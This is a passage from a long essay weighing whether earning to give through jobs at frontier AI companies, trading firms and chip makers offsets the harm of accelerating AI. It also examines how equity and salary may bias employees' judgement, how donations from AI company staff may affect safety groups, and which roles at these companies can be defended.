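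This estimate leaves out the $6 billion cloud contract, which could raise or lower the result. Jane Street uses the chips it rents under the contract to train models on market data, so AI companies can't use them, but its payments also help CoreWeave build more data centres. Counting the $6 billion in the same way as the shares would raise the break-even gift to $20,000.

A firm's plans can also change after someone joins. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models rivalled OpenAI's in early 2025, grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund run by Liang Wenfeng. Liang began buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021 (Ma, 2025, *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek*). WIRED's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* traces DeepSeek to the fund's deep learning research branch, and High-Flyer's research budget paid for DeepSeek's work. A trader who joined High-Flyer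 in 2019 to earn to give would have had a normal finance job, but four years later the fund's profits were paying for one of the world's strongest AI companies.

Other firms could follow. Caixin Global (2025) reports that the founders of Chinese quantitative funds see AI as a natural extension of trading, since both need a lot of mathematics and computing power. A CoreWeave sales executive said that Jane Street "operates like a frontier lab". The executive was flattering a customer, but a donor at such a firm should still check each year what the firm is building.

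Avoiding AI altogether isn't realistic in finance. MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process* lists five British investment trusts that held shares in Anthropic before it went public, including one with 7.5% of its assets in the company. The managers of those trusts and the savers who own them are investors in frontier AI. It makes more sense to ask how much new money a firm puts into AI companies, and whether they could easily have found it elsewhere.

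### Chips, cloud computing and smaller AI companies

Ordinary technology jobs are closer to AI development than they were when 80,000 Hours listed Kaufman's work at Google as neutral. Google now builds frontier models, funded partly by profits from its other products. Amazon has put billions into Anthropic, a stake worth about $74 billion on paper by April 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Nvidia and Microsoft joined Anthropic's February funding round. The Information reported that Nvidia agreed in August to buy Hugging Face, which hosts freely available AI models, for $12.9 billion.

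A chip engineer affects AI progress mainly through better chips, which help every AI company at once, so rivals' losses don't cancel part of the effect. On Cotra's and Tadepalli's figures, computing power accounts for about two-thirds of AI progress. Suppose Nvidia's staff of about 40,000 deserve credit for a quarter of all progress, and the rest of the chips' share goes to factories, rival designers and paying customers. Each Nvidia employee would then bring dangerous AI forward by 3.3 minutes a year, or 2.3 minutes if 30% of that would have happened anyway.

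Smaller AI companies vary more in how much they speed up AI. Many build products on a frontier company's models, so they do so mainly by being customers. In the chatbot calculation, each $1 of revenue leads an AI company to raise and spend about 70 cents more. An engineer whose product sends $100,000 a year to a frontier company adds about $70,000 a year to AI spending, enough to speed up AI by 22 seconds. An engineer at a company that makes payroll software and pays for a few AI subscriptions adds much less.

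Some small companies sell to frontier companies instead of buying from them. Mercor, for example, recruits experts to produce training data for AI models, so working there is much closer to capabilities work. Other small companies publish the models they train, so anyone can build on them. A company's size is therefore a poor guide to how much it speeds up AI, and it's worth asking who its customers are.

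### Comparing the jobs

The table compares the three jobs with the original engineer's offer from a frontier AI company. The pay for the trader, the chip engineer and the smaller company's engineer is assumed. Everyone gives away half their pay, and the gift excludes the $20,000 a year they would have donated anyway. The break-even gifts are based on the assumption that an extra year of preparation is worth $10 billion.

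| Job | Pay | Extra gift | Acceleration per year | Break-even gift | Gift ÷ break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trader | $550,000 | $255,000 | 9 seconds | $3,000 | about 90 |
| Engineer at a smaller AI company | $200,000 | $80,000 | 22 seconds | $7,000 | 11 |
| Chip engineer | $300,000 | $130,000 | 2.3 minutes | $44,000 | 3 |
| Engineer at a frontier AI company | $550,000 | $255,000 | 13 minutes | $247,000 | 1 |

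If an extra year is worth $22 billion instead, all four ratios fall by more than half, the chip engineer's to 1.4, but their order stays the same. The order would change only if the guesses about acceleration were badly wrong, for example if a trader's firm started its own AI company.

The figure for the trader's pay may even be too low. The Next Web's *Jane Street commits $6 billion to CoreWeave* (2026) puts Jane Street's net trading revenue at $20.5 billion in a year, almost $6 million per employee. But few people can get such a job, and the pay partly depends on AI. Private investments, mostly in Anthropic, supplied about 12% of the firm's trading revenue in one quarter of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street’s Trading Haul Juiced by Surging Bet on Anthropic* (2025). In July 2026 Jane Street lost about $15 billion, partly through its stake in a hedge fund that had bet heavily on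 AI shares, according to Wallstreetcn's *AI股神”爆仓拖累，Jane Street7月巨亏150亿，十年来首次单月亏损！*. So a crash in AI shares could reduce donations from traders and AI company staff at the same time.

Traders usually find it easiest to leave. They get most of their pay in cash, so they can donate it within months, before large donations from AI company shares make each dollar less effective. They can resign after a yearly bonus without giving up much, although some firms hold part of it back. Many contracts stop them from joining a competitor for months, but that doesn't matter to someone who is leaving to work for a charity.

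Chip engineers at listed companies can sell or donate each batch of shares as it vests, but they lose the unvested shares if they quit. Engineers at smaller AI companies have less money to lose, because their options may never be worth anything and often can't be sold. Their skills are also closer than traders' skills to what AI safety groups need, so if they decide that their employer is doing harm, they can more easily move into safety research instead of only paying for it.

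## Does the pay distort the judgement of employees and of the groups they fund?

A harmful job may make it harder for an engineer to notice the harm, and so to decide to leave. The value of an extra year of preparation, the good done by a grant and the share of the work that someone else would have done are all guesses. An engineer at a frontier AI company makes those guesses while earning $550,000 a year from an employer with its own views on them. Experiments show that taking a side changes how people read evidence, but nobody seems to have measured how much this happens at AI companies. Several senior staff still say publicly that AI could kill everyone, so the job may change what people are willing to do about the danger more than whether they believe in it.

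### Where the pressure comes from

Equity gives staff a reason to oppose slowing down, because their shares lose value if rivals don't slow down too, and a reason to stay, because they lose any unvested shares when they resign. Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), his first shares would have vested two months later. If his grant had been $1 million vesting evenly over four years, those first shares would have been worth $125,000. Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, but his resignation post accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Researchers who had resigned over safety before him, particularly from Google, had stayed for years, presumably long enough to collect their stock.

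People also get used to a salary. An engineer who buys a house on $550,000 a year can't easily go back to $200,000, and so has a reason to believe that the job is fine. Large donations reduce this pressure, because someone who has always given away half is used to only $275,000 before tax. But the habit of giving can fade. One donor on the Effective Altruism Forum finds earning to give lonely, since colleagues at an ordinary firm think it odd and nobody else pushes the donor to keep giving. At Anthropic, where many colleagues donate too, an engineer may keep giving for longer than at a trading firm.

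Their views on AI are more at risk there because AI is what their colleagues talk about. Coxon described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help people justify pushing ahead. Status has a similar effect. One Anthropic employee doubted that equity affected them much, but said they were influenced by, among other things, having a stable, prestigious job, fearing they would hurt people's feelings, and enjoying inside knowledge.

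Finally, some companies have limited what people can say. Before OpenAI dropped the practice in May 2024, it could cancel the vested equity of departing staff who refused to promise never to criticise it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, refused even though he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI later let former staff keep their shares. Anthropic had put similar promises into some severance agreements, and said in July 2024 that it wouldn't enforce them. In June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter from current and former staff, asked frontier companies to let people speak about risks.

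The law only partly protects employees who report risks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that whistleblower protection is generally weaker in private companies than in government, and that a company may break its own safety policy without breaking any law. California's SB 53 has since protected some staff who report catastrophic risks, but mainly those whose job is to manage such risks, so a capabilities engineer may not qualify.

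### What taking a side does to people

The most useful experiments come from outside AI research. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) had 49 pairs of business students negotiate over a road accident. One student played an injured motorcyclist suing for $100,000, and the other played the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of evidence and guessed what a judge had awarded based on it, with a reward for accuracy. They then had 30 minutes to settle, and every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in pretend legal fees, which counted against their course grade.

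In the 26 pairs who only negotiated, the motorcyclists' guesses averaged $21,783 higher than the drivers', and 35% of pairs failed to settle. The other 23 pairs first wrote down the weaknesses in their own case. Their guesses differed by only $4,676, a gap that could easily be due to chance, and one pair failed to settle. In the team's earlier work, just telling people about the bias had not reduced it. They expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

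In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) conclude from a series of such studies that the bias seems to come from how people read the evidence. In one study, 28% of pairs failed to settle when they learned their sides before reading the case, but only 6% failed when they learned them afterwards. The bias also appeared outside the laboratory, in pay talks between Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards, so experience doesn't remove it.

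These results carry over uncomfortably to AI companies. The students had very little at stake and played their roles only briefly, yet their judgement shifted, so giving away the whole salary may not protect an engineer who has joined a side. However, the students were trying to win an argument, whereas most engineers work on technical problems. The students also learned what the judge had decided, while an engineer who is wrong about extinction may never get a useful correction. The experiments suggest that people should work out their views on AI risk before they apply, and list the arguments against their employer instead of just promising to stay alert.

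Other research tests whether a job can make people less honest. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, recruited 128 employees of a large international bank and 80 from other banks. Some answered questions about their work and the others about their leisure time. All then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results, which could earn them up to $200. Nobody could check individual tosses, but an honest group should report winning about half the time. At the large bank, those asked about leisure reported winning 51.6% of tosses, while those asked about work reported 58.2%. In a similar test, 133 people from other industries showed no such difference.

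*Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo, 2019) repeated the experiment with 768 bankers and 514 other professionals in Europe, the Middle East and the Asia Pacific region, and found no significant effect of thinking about work. But only 2 of the 27 financial institutions the researchers approached agreed to take part, both commercial banks (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*, 2019). Cohn and colleagues replied that banks with a history of misconduct were probably the most likely to refuse. The safest reading is that some, but not all, banks' cultures make people less honest.

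The coin-flip research on bankers is weaker evidence about AI engineers than the negotiation studies are, because lying about a coin flip isn't the same as sincerely believing something convenient. But a 2019 study found that bankers were about as dishonest when the winnings went to charity as when they kept the money, so planning to give money away doesn't seem to make people more careful about how they get it.

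### Elmore's warning

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks people who join frontier AI companies to do good are fooling themselves. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025), she argues that joining OpenAI to work on safety made some sense around 2016, when a few people could still shape a small company. After ChatGPT showed how valuable the product was, she says, one idealist in a company of 1,000 people with investors to satisfy had no chance of changing it, and "the influence goes entirely the other way."

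Elmore's main complaint is that working at AI companies, hoping to work there or having friends there keeps people from telling the public that the companies should stop. Elmore thinks the harm from this silence outweighs the value of any safety research they do.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who replied, called the advice overstated and probably harmful if people took it literally. He said the idea that everyone inevitably gets corrupted didn't match his impression of people at these companies. He thought people hoping for jobs in AI policy were under more pressure to keep quiet about their views, and that experience at an AI company gives critics more knowledge and a bigger audience. At most, he argued, Elmore had shown that some people should keep their distance. Another reply listed reasons to take such jobs, including the chance to steer a company at a critical moment, warn governments,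 and donate.

A commenter called Jason was more sympathetic. He suspected that almost everyone thinks they influence others more than others influence them, which can't be true of everyone. That gives an engineer joining 5,600 people good reason to expect to be influenced more than they influence others. Jason also asked whether things would get worse if less worried people replaced all the worried staff. Elmore expected almost no change inside the companies. When someone asked why the companies pay so much for people who make no difference, another commenter suggested that these people might still be helping to build profitable AI, even if they weren't making it safer. If so, an engineer who earns to give there can expect to do the harm without gaining any influence.

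The warning "you will be corrupted" is too strong as a prediction about beliefs. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reported that when Coxon resigned, two colleagues who stayed agreed with much of what he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff usually hold the most equity, so they should worry least if equity made people complacent. But many of them joined or founded Anthropic because they were already worried, so this doesn't show that equity has no effect.

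Elmore could reply that Hubinger and Marks still work there. Value drift is a gradual change that someone's earlier self would not have endorsed, and it can affect what people will put up with without changing their beliefs. Geoff Penington of OpenAI used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, but wrote in July 2026 that "right now I kind of wish it was harder". Penington's beliefs have moved towards caution, but the wish alone doesn't slow progress. Coxon asked researchers directly whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

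### Should Carlsmith have refused the equity?

When Joe Carlsmith announced his move to Anthropic, a reader on LessWrong asked why he felt comfortable taking equity. If his work on Claude's character suggested that a model was unsafe to train or release, saying so might cost him a lot of money.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, and said it was greatest for the company's leaders, who have the most equity and the most influence. But he didn't want to turn down that much money casually. He might donate some of it, and he also cared about security, his family and the freedom to choose later work. He also wasn't sure what general rule would be best. Paying all staff in cash would remove the problem, but if only safety staff gave up equity, their jobs would pay much less than capabilities jobs and attract fewer good researchers. He decided to accept the shares for now and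 reconsider as he learned more about the role.

Another Anthropic employee, who had made a legally binding pledge to give half their equity to charity, thought their own shares hardly mattered because colleagues had pledged so much to similar causes that anyone who cared about those causes already wanted Anthropic to prosper. The employee also couldn't recall ever thinking about the share price when arguing for safety measures that would cost the company money. They guessed that living in Berkeley or San Francisco shaped people's views on these questions at least ten times as much as the shares did. A reader objected that people don't notice everything that influences them, and the students who thought they were immune to bias are good evidence for that.

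Some participants thought that equity could make a warning more convincing, because someone who tells colleagues to slow down can add that they themselves will lose money too. The argument works less well outside the company, where many people assume that talk of extinction is a sales pitch. One participant therefore cared more about Carlsmith's shares than about other people's, since Carlsmith might one day need the public to trust him.

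The rule on holding equity should probably depend on the job. US auditors may not own shares in the companies they audit, however honest they are, because the public can't check their motives. Staff who decide whether a model is safe are in a similar position and should ideally hold no equity. An ordinary engineer doesn't make those decisions, so the main danger is that unvested shares will distort the engineer's decision about whether to stay. Refusing the shares would remove that danger, but it would also give up much of the money the engineer planned to donate.

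### Who signs, stays and leaves

The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* might seem to show that high pay hasn't silenced anyone. A copy of its signatory list from the day it was published has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Carlsmith and Coxon both signed, and Coxon resigned about six weeks later. Mowshowitz reproduces an estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by that evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind.

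Signing required little sacrifice, however. Amodei signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. The letter also doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A slowdown that binds every company also threatens the signatories' equity least, because no rival gets ahead. Competition is a fair reason to ask for a joint slowdown, but the request also lets people call for caution without giving anything up first.

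Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about extinction from AI, thought the letter played down the danger. He wrote that experts disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or over 90%, and that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about it like that. Mowshowitz shared some of his complaints but thought that stronger wording would have attracted fewer signatures. The Decoder found from comments on the letter's website that the signatories don't all agree either.

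The gap between Anthropic and the others may exist because Anthropic attracts more people who fear AI, or because its employees find it easier to admit that fear. Nobody knows why the other 90% didn't sign. Some may disagree, and some may not have seen it. The signatures show that worried people work at these companies, but not how their views have changed since they joined.

Resignations can also be misleading, because they can change the average opinion among the remaining staff even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees are very worried about AI. If 20% of them and 5% of the others quit each year, the worried group will fall from 10% of the remaining staff to about 6% in three years. Outsiders might think the pay had corrupted employees' judgement. They also hear far more from people who quit in protest than from people who stopped worrying. Axios' *AI+*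 (2026) reported a burst of warnings and departures in a single week that February.

The best evidence would come from asking new hires how dangerous they think AI is, what would make them resign, and how much they intend to give, then repeating the questions every year, even after they leave the company. The companies could easily run such a survey, but none seems to have been published.

### Giving the money up

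While considering a job on Google DeepMind's safety team, Jay Bailey took a precaution against being swayed by the pay. He promised himself and several people close to him that, if he joined a frontier company, he would donate everything he earned beyond what a less lucrative job would pay. He lost much of his interest in the job almost immediately, although he didn't yet have an offer and already lived well below his means. Until then he hadn't noticed that the money was affecting him. This is only one person's account, but it fits the experiments, in which people couldn't see their own bias.

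Bailey was applying for safety jobs, but the same promise works differently for someone who takes a job for the money. The table, which ignores tax, shows what would happen if an engineer earning $550,000 a year left for a job paying $200,000 and donated $20,000 of that.

| What the engineer does with the pay | Engineer keeps | Effect of quitting on the engineer | Effect of quitting on charities |
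|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | $550,000 | Loses $370,000 | Gain $20,000 |
| Gives away half | $275,000 | Loses $95,000 | Lose $255,000 |
| Makes Bailey's promise | $180,000 | No change | Lose $350,000 |
| Destroys everything above $100,000 | $100,000 | Gains $80,000 | Gain $20,000 |

If an engineer who donates most of their salary quits, the charities bear most of the loss, but the loss is no smaller. Whether donating makes the engineer's judgement less biased depends on whether they feel their own loss or the charities' loss more. Bailey said the good his donations might do was too abstract to move him as much as a large salary did. Someone who has built a career around donating may feel the opposite, and greed is easier to resist than the thought that quitting would cost a safety group $350,000 a year. One commenter's point that Bailey's donations could fund neglected projects became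 an argument for taking the Google DeepMind job after all.

Donated equity makes this worse. The early Anthropic employee who pledges half of $4 million keeps $2 million, and charities get $8 million with the match. If a cautious decision lowered the share price by 20%, the employee would lose $400,000 and the charities $1.6 million. An employee who cares as much about the charities' money as their own would therefore count the loss as $2 million, compared with $800,000 for a colleague with the same equity who never planned to give.

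The same reasoning applies to everyone's pledges together. Suppose that a tenth of the $92 billion in pledged and matched shares will go to AI safety, and that an extra year of preparation is worth $10 billion. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining, which forecasters think will gain the world up to 3 days, would then be worth up to about $82 million. A 0.9% fall in the share price would cost AI safety as much. A sincere donor could conclude that Anthropic shouldn't have delayed pretraining, but would be relying on several guesses that favour the company. The shares reached a record four days after Amodei announced the delay, so caution doesn't always cost investors money.

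One participant in the LessWrong discussion of offsets suggested promising to "burn" everything above about $100,000 by giving it to a random ineffective charity. The extra pay would then give an employee neither a personal nor a charitable reason to stay. But this defeats the purpose of earning to give, since $450,000 a year would be wasted and nothing would offset the harm done by the work. The promise makes more sense for someone in a safety role whose independence matters more than their money. Status, colleagues and interesting work would still give them reasons to stay.

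Binding pledges stop people from deciding later to keep the money, but leave them with just as much reason to want the company to grow. They can also commit people to a less useful kind of gift. The Anthropic employee who had pledged half their equity wondered whether that had been a mistake, because political donations, which can't come from the pledged shares, might do more good. Selling shares on a fixed schedule, as soon as the rules allow, and donating the cash would at least stop the employee's gifts from depending on the share price for years.

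Friends from outside the AI community can help protect a person's judgement. Jason suggested that people at AI companies keep enough of their social life elsewhere that leaving the company wouldn't mean losing it, and Carlsmith planned to stay in touch with people who held a range of views. But many people who worry about AI live near each other, read the same forums and know staff at the same companies, so a friend at another nonprofit may have picked up the same opinions.

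Jason also suggested publishing conditions under which someone would consider leaving, and stricter ones under which they would leave. It is hard to choose conditions that the person can't reinterpret later. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee speaking for himself, said he would want no part in building an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, his decision would depend on whether stopping would persuade governments or rivals to act. Most real cases will probably be unclear, and everyone will have reasons to think that stopping wouldn't persuade anyone.

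A better condition for leaving is one that other people can check. Carlsmith came close when he said that being unable to write publicly as much as he wanted would be a strong reason to leave. An engineer could promise to quit if the company released a model against the advice of an outside evaluator, or if their own estimate of the break-even gift rose above what they were donating. They should write down that estimate before starting and give it to a friend who opposes the job. Each year they could list the best reasons to leave, as the students listed the weaknesses in their own case, and ask the friend what they had missed.

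### The groups that take the money

Safety groups that rely on donations from AI company staff may come to judge those companies more kindly. Research in other fields shows that conclusions can differ greatly depending on who funds the work. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites a review of nutrition studies, which found that studies fully funded by industry were about seven times more likely to reach conclusions that suited the industry than studies with no industry funding. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) reports that scientists with tobacco funding were less likely to link second-hand smoke to lung cancer.

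Industry money can distort research even when the scientists are honest. A company can fund researchers who already agree with it, which *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* calls industrial selection. Donations from AI company staff could have the same effect. Suppose a group that studies how models work and a group that campaigns to stop AI development each have $10 million a year. If staff give them another $100 million, 90% of it to the researchers, the campaigners' share of the money will fall from half to a sixth. Nobody has been bribed and both groups have more money than before, but the public will hear much less from the campaigners relative to the researchers.

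*EA as a Moloch nobody chose* predicts something like this for Anthropic's donors, even if they don't agree on everything, because they share information, friends, advisers and a stake in the company's success. But it also notes that Anthropic has thousands of staff with varied opinions, that some of them may fund groups close to the campaign for a pause, and that employees of drug companies often donate to the industry's critics. Governments are also spending more on AI safety, which makes the field less dependent on any one set of donors. Employees' donations also differ from a company's research budget in that no manager chooses the grants.

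Staff political donations give the clearest evidence so far, and it is mixed. Transformer found that many of the largest donors appear to work in areas related to AI safety, and Anthropic said that its employees give as private citizens. The top recipient of Anthropic employees' donations, Alex Bores, is a critic of the industry who has accused technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. But his example, as reported in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), was OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main rivals.

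Groups that evaluate the companies have the most to lose from such gifts. According to a forum post by METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, METR used to accept donations from individual AI company employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and if such gifts made up less than half its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out donations made or directed by frontier AI company employees. This is a stronger safeguard, but METR still depends on the companies for access to their models and data. Barnes also wrote that the pay AI companies offer makes it harder for METR to recruit, so METR needs more money.

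FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, is less strict than METR and the Astralis Foundation. It does paid work for companies that develop AI for profit but caps this revenue at 10% of its total, according to *We are committed to transparency*. The cap makes it easier to cope with losing any one customer, though gifts from individual staff at these companies could still become a large part of the budget.

A group that refuses employees' money can still have ties to AI companies, because some large donors own shares too. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, invested in the same round. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a critical commentary, calls Tallinn the primary funder of SaferAI, which rates how well AI companies manage risk, and adds that an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. The article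 accepts that SaferAI has lowered ratings and so isn't simply friendly to the companies, but criticises it for publishing no conflict-of-interest policy. Publishing one would be an easy improvement, and readers could then compare a group's ratings of Anthropic with its ratings of companies in which its funders have no stake.

METR's rule matters to an engineer choosing between jobs. A trader who earns to give can fund METR's independent checks on frontier AI companies, but an engineer at one of those companies can't.

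## Which roles at a frontier AI company can be defended on these grounds?

The easiest jobs to defend are those that reduce risk directly, such as protecting models from theft or testing them for danger. These jobs hardly need donations to justify them. Jobs in capabilities research, sales and general operations have to be justified either by the donations or by a belief that the company makes the world safer. On the middle estimates, the donations of an ordinary capabilities researcher who gives away half their income barely offset the harm of the work, so the justification often depends on that belief about the company.

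### What advisers and critics recommend

80,000 Hours advises people against taking most jobs at frontier AI companies unless they trust the leadership enough to "feel awesome" about the company's influence. It favours safety research, some governance work, roles that design the company's safety policies, and information security. These jobs target a particular danger, so they can lower risk even if the company as a whole raises it. 80,000 Hours suggests judging a company by costly actions, such as big spending decisions, more than by statements or the opinions of staff, whom the company hired partly because they believe in it.

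Some people who fear AI think no role at these companies can be defended, because most safety work there either helps sell the next model or gives the company an excuse to keep building bigger ones. They also doubt that a worried employee could raise the alarm at the right moment. Senior staff see the most sensitive information, a whistleblower usually gets only one chance, and evidence that alarms an insider may not convince others. They would rather engineers worked in policy or for independent evaluators. This is good advice for the average hire, but it is harder to apply to someone who stops thieves from copying a dangerous model that already exists.

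Carlsmith takes a position between these. He thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He thinks frontier companies are unusually well placed to share evidence of danger, study the strongest models and support good regulation, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do so. But he distrusts any defence that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would cripple its business.

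Carlsmith also thinks that working at a harmful company can be right. An employee normally adds a little to whatever the organisation is already doing, but some people's work counteracts it. He knows safety researchers at companies he trusts less than Anthropic who he thinks are right to be there. A capabilities engineer has much less room to counteract what the company does. So whether the company does good on balance isn't decisive for Carlsmith, but it is nearly decisive for an engineer who earns to give.

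Leo Gao, a safety researcher at OpenAI, proposed that safety staff pledge to refuse capabilities work, check whether each project does good on balance even if it is labelled as safety, resist the pull of promotion, and stay in touch with safety experts outside the big companies. Gao thinks some safety work at these companies is good but that the average project probably isn't. The pledge would have barred Gao from improving reinforcement learning from human feedback, so Gao studied how the technique fails instead. One objection was that people who sign may persuade themselves that their projects are good. The pledge is strict for donors, because under it no gift makes up for capabilities work.

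Others want people to leave personal career choices alone. Eevee (2023) argued in *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic* that outsiders can't see someone's reasons for taking a job and that few people welcome unsolicited advice. Eevee was defending only effective altruists (EAs) in safety roles, and thought that choosing capabilities research over the many alternatives seemed wrong. Most replies still disagreed. Kaufman asked whether the rule would also protect someone planning to engineer bird flu viruses to spread between mammals, and another commenter pointed out that it would have discouraged people from challenging staff at FTX.

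The harshest reply came from Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. He called earning to give through capabilities work more reprehensible than stealing from FTX's customers and donating the money. He then conceded that the average capabilities researcher does less harm than Bankman-Fried did, since each one raises the risk only slightly. By the estimates above, this is true for a single year, in which an engineer's work causes about 2,000 expected deaths, while the loss at FTX was as bad as about 14,000 deaths. After seven years, the engineer would have done as much expected harm, before counting any donations.

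### Role by role

| Role | What the defence rests on | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | Donations, or trust in the company | Time to prepare is worth more than the gifts can buy |
| Product and sales | Donations, or trust in the company | The sales bring new money into AI |
| Operations | Donations, or trust in the company | The job helps the company hire researchers faster |
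| Security | The work | Better security mostly lets the company train sooner |
| Safety research | The work, with donations as a supplement | The research mostly improves the product |
| Policy | The work | The company uses it to weaken laws |

People sometimes defend taking capabilities jobs by arguing that they can later use what they learn for safety. 80,000 Hours thinks this argument has some merit but is wary of it, because people can use it to excuse unethical work. Critics who oppose all such jobs add that these companies hire so selectively that anyone who gets an offer could probably already do good research elsewhere.

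Operations jobs vary in their effects. 80,000 Hours thinks that someone who helps a safety team work with the rest of the company can do good, but a recruiter who fills research posts may speed up AI more than a researcher does. Operations jobs with modest salaries also leave less money to donate.

Security is the least controversial of the six roles. 80,000 Hours guesses that securing powerful models is good however responsible the company is, because a stolen model could end up with someone who ignores the risks. But Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment, so excellent security engineers might shorten the next such delay. This objection seems small, since the delay exists to make the model harder to steal, but it is a reason to ask whether the company would use better security to be safer or only to go faster.

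For safety researchers, the problem is that the job may change after they accept it. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies inviting applicants for risk-reducing roles to try out for other ones. Inside the company, an employee can gradually go from asking how much good a project would do for safety to asking only whether it could ever help. One critic of OpenAI described a friend who had decided, after a lot of thought, that their alignment work there was good. A few months after leaving, the friend was aghast at concerns they had once dismissed.

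Another critic was only about 55% confident that a safety job advertised by OpenAI had much to do with preventing extinction, and about 25% confident that it did more good than harm. Defenders replied that people who took such jobs to do safety research, such as studying how humans can supervise stronger AI systems, had generally been able to do that research and publish it. This shows that people in these jobs can do real safety research, but it doesn't show that the research makes AI safer.

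Policy staff can do a lot of good if they get their company to ask for stronger laws than it otherwise would. 80,000 Hours credits company governance teams with contributing to a US executive order on AI, but warns that they are helping to write the rules for their own employer. Critics accuse Anthropic of trying to weaken New York's RAISE Act and SB 1047, a strict California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. But Amodei now proposes a law that would let the government block both the training and the release of dangerous models. Lifland, who thinks Anthropic is moving too slowly on safety, supports that power. Public essays are a poor guide to a lobbyist's daily work, so applicants should find out what the company has asked legislators for in private.

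### Does any of these companies do more good than harm?

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". By 24 November it had more than 1,000 signatories, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the organisers' three main charges: that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage, that in February it dropped its commitments to pause whether or not rivals did, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills.

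Kutz, whose account of complicity covers anyone who means to play a part in a group's wrong, signed the statement, as did Elmore and Soares. Guillaume Verdon also signed, though he founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible and presumably doesn't object to acceleration. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of how many people think Anthropic makes extinction more likely. The signatories all complain that Anthropic is racing like its rivals while calling itself the safe company. If they are right, an engineer can't count the company's good influence as a reason to join Anthropic, but they haven't given the engineer a reason to prefer OpenAI.

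The charge of broken promises goes back further. Several people who spoke to Amodei in Anthropic's early years, including Moskovitz, understood that the company would avoid pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic said did push the frontier. Some employees have replied that holding back was a strategy at the time and never a formal commitment. Even if so, people who invested or took jobs because of it relied on something the company could change without telling them. Someone who joins today because of a safety policy takes the same risk.

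Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission, and would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. To influence rivals without relying on their goodwill, he asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works better for the company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will go well if everyone does their job.

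A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) argued that stopping alone would be a mistake if things have an 80% chance of going right when Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly and a 60% chance when anyone else does. To weigh this against the harm of acceleration, suppose also that a year of work by all of Anthropic's staff makes the company 20 percentage points likelier to build advanced AI first. The work then lowers the chance of disaster by 0.2 × 20 = 4 points. If it also brings dangerous AI forward by 90 days, and a year of preparation would lower the chance of disaster by 1 point, the lost time raises that chance by about 0.25 points, so on these figures the company does far more good than harm.

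The result depends almost entirely on how much safer Anthropic is than its rivals. The two effects cancel if its advantage is about 1.2 points instead of 20, or about 6 points if a year of preparation is worth 5 points. They also cancel if Anthropic's success makes every company hurry, and so lowers the chance of a good outcome by nearly 4 points whoever wins. Nobody has measured Anthropic's advantage or the effect of its success. If an engineer accepts the 20-point advantage, it is a much stronger defence of the job than any donation could be, and otherwise the donations are the only defence.

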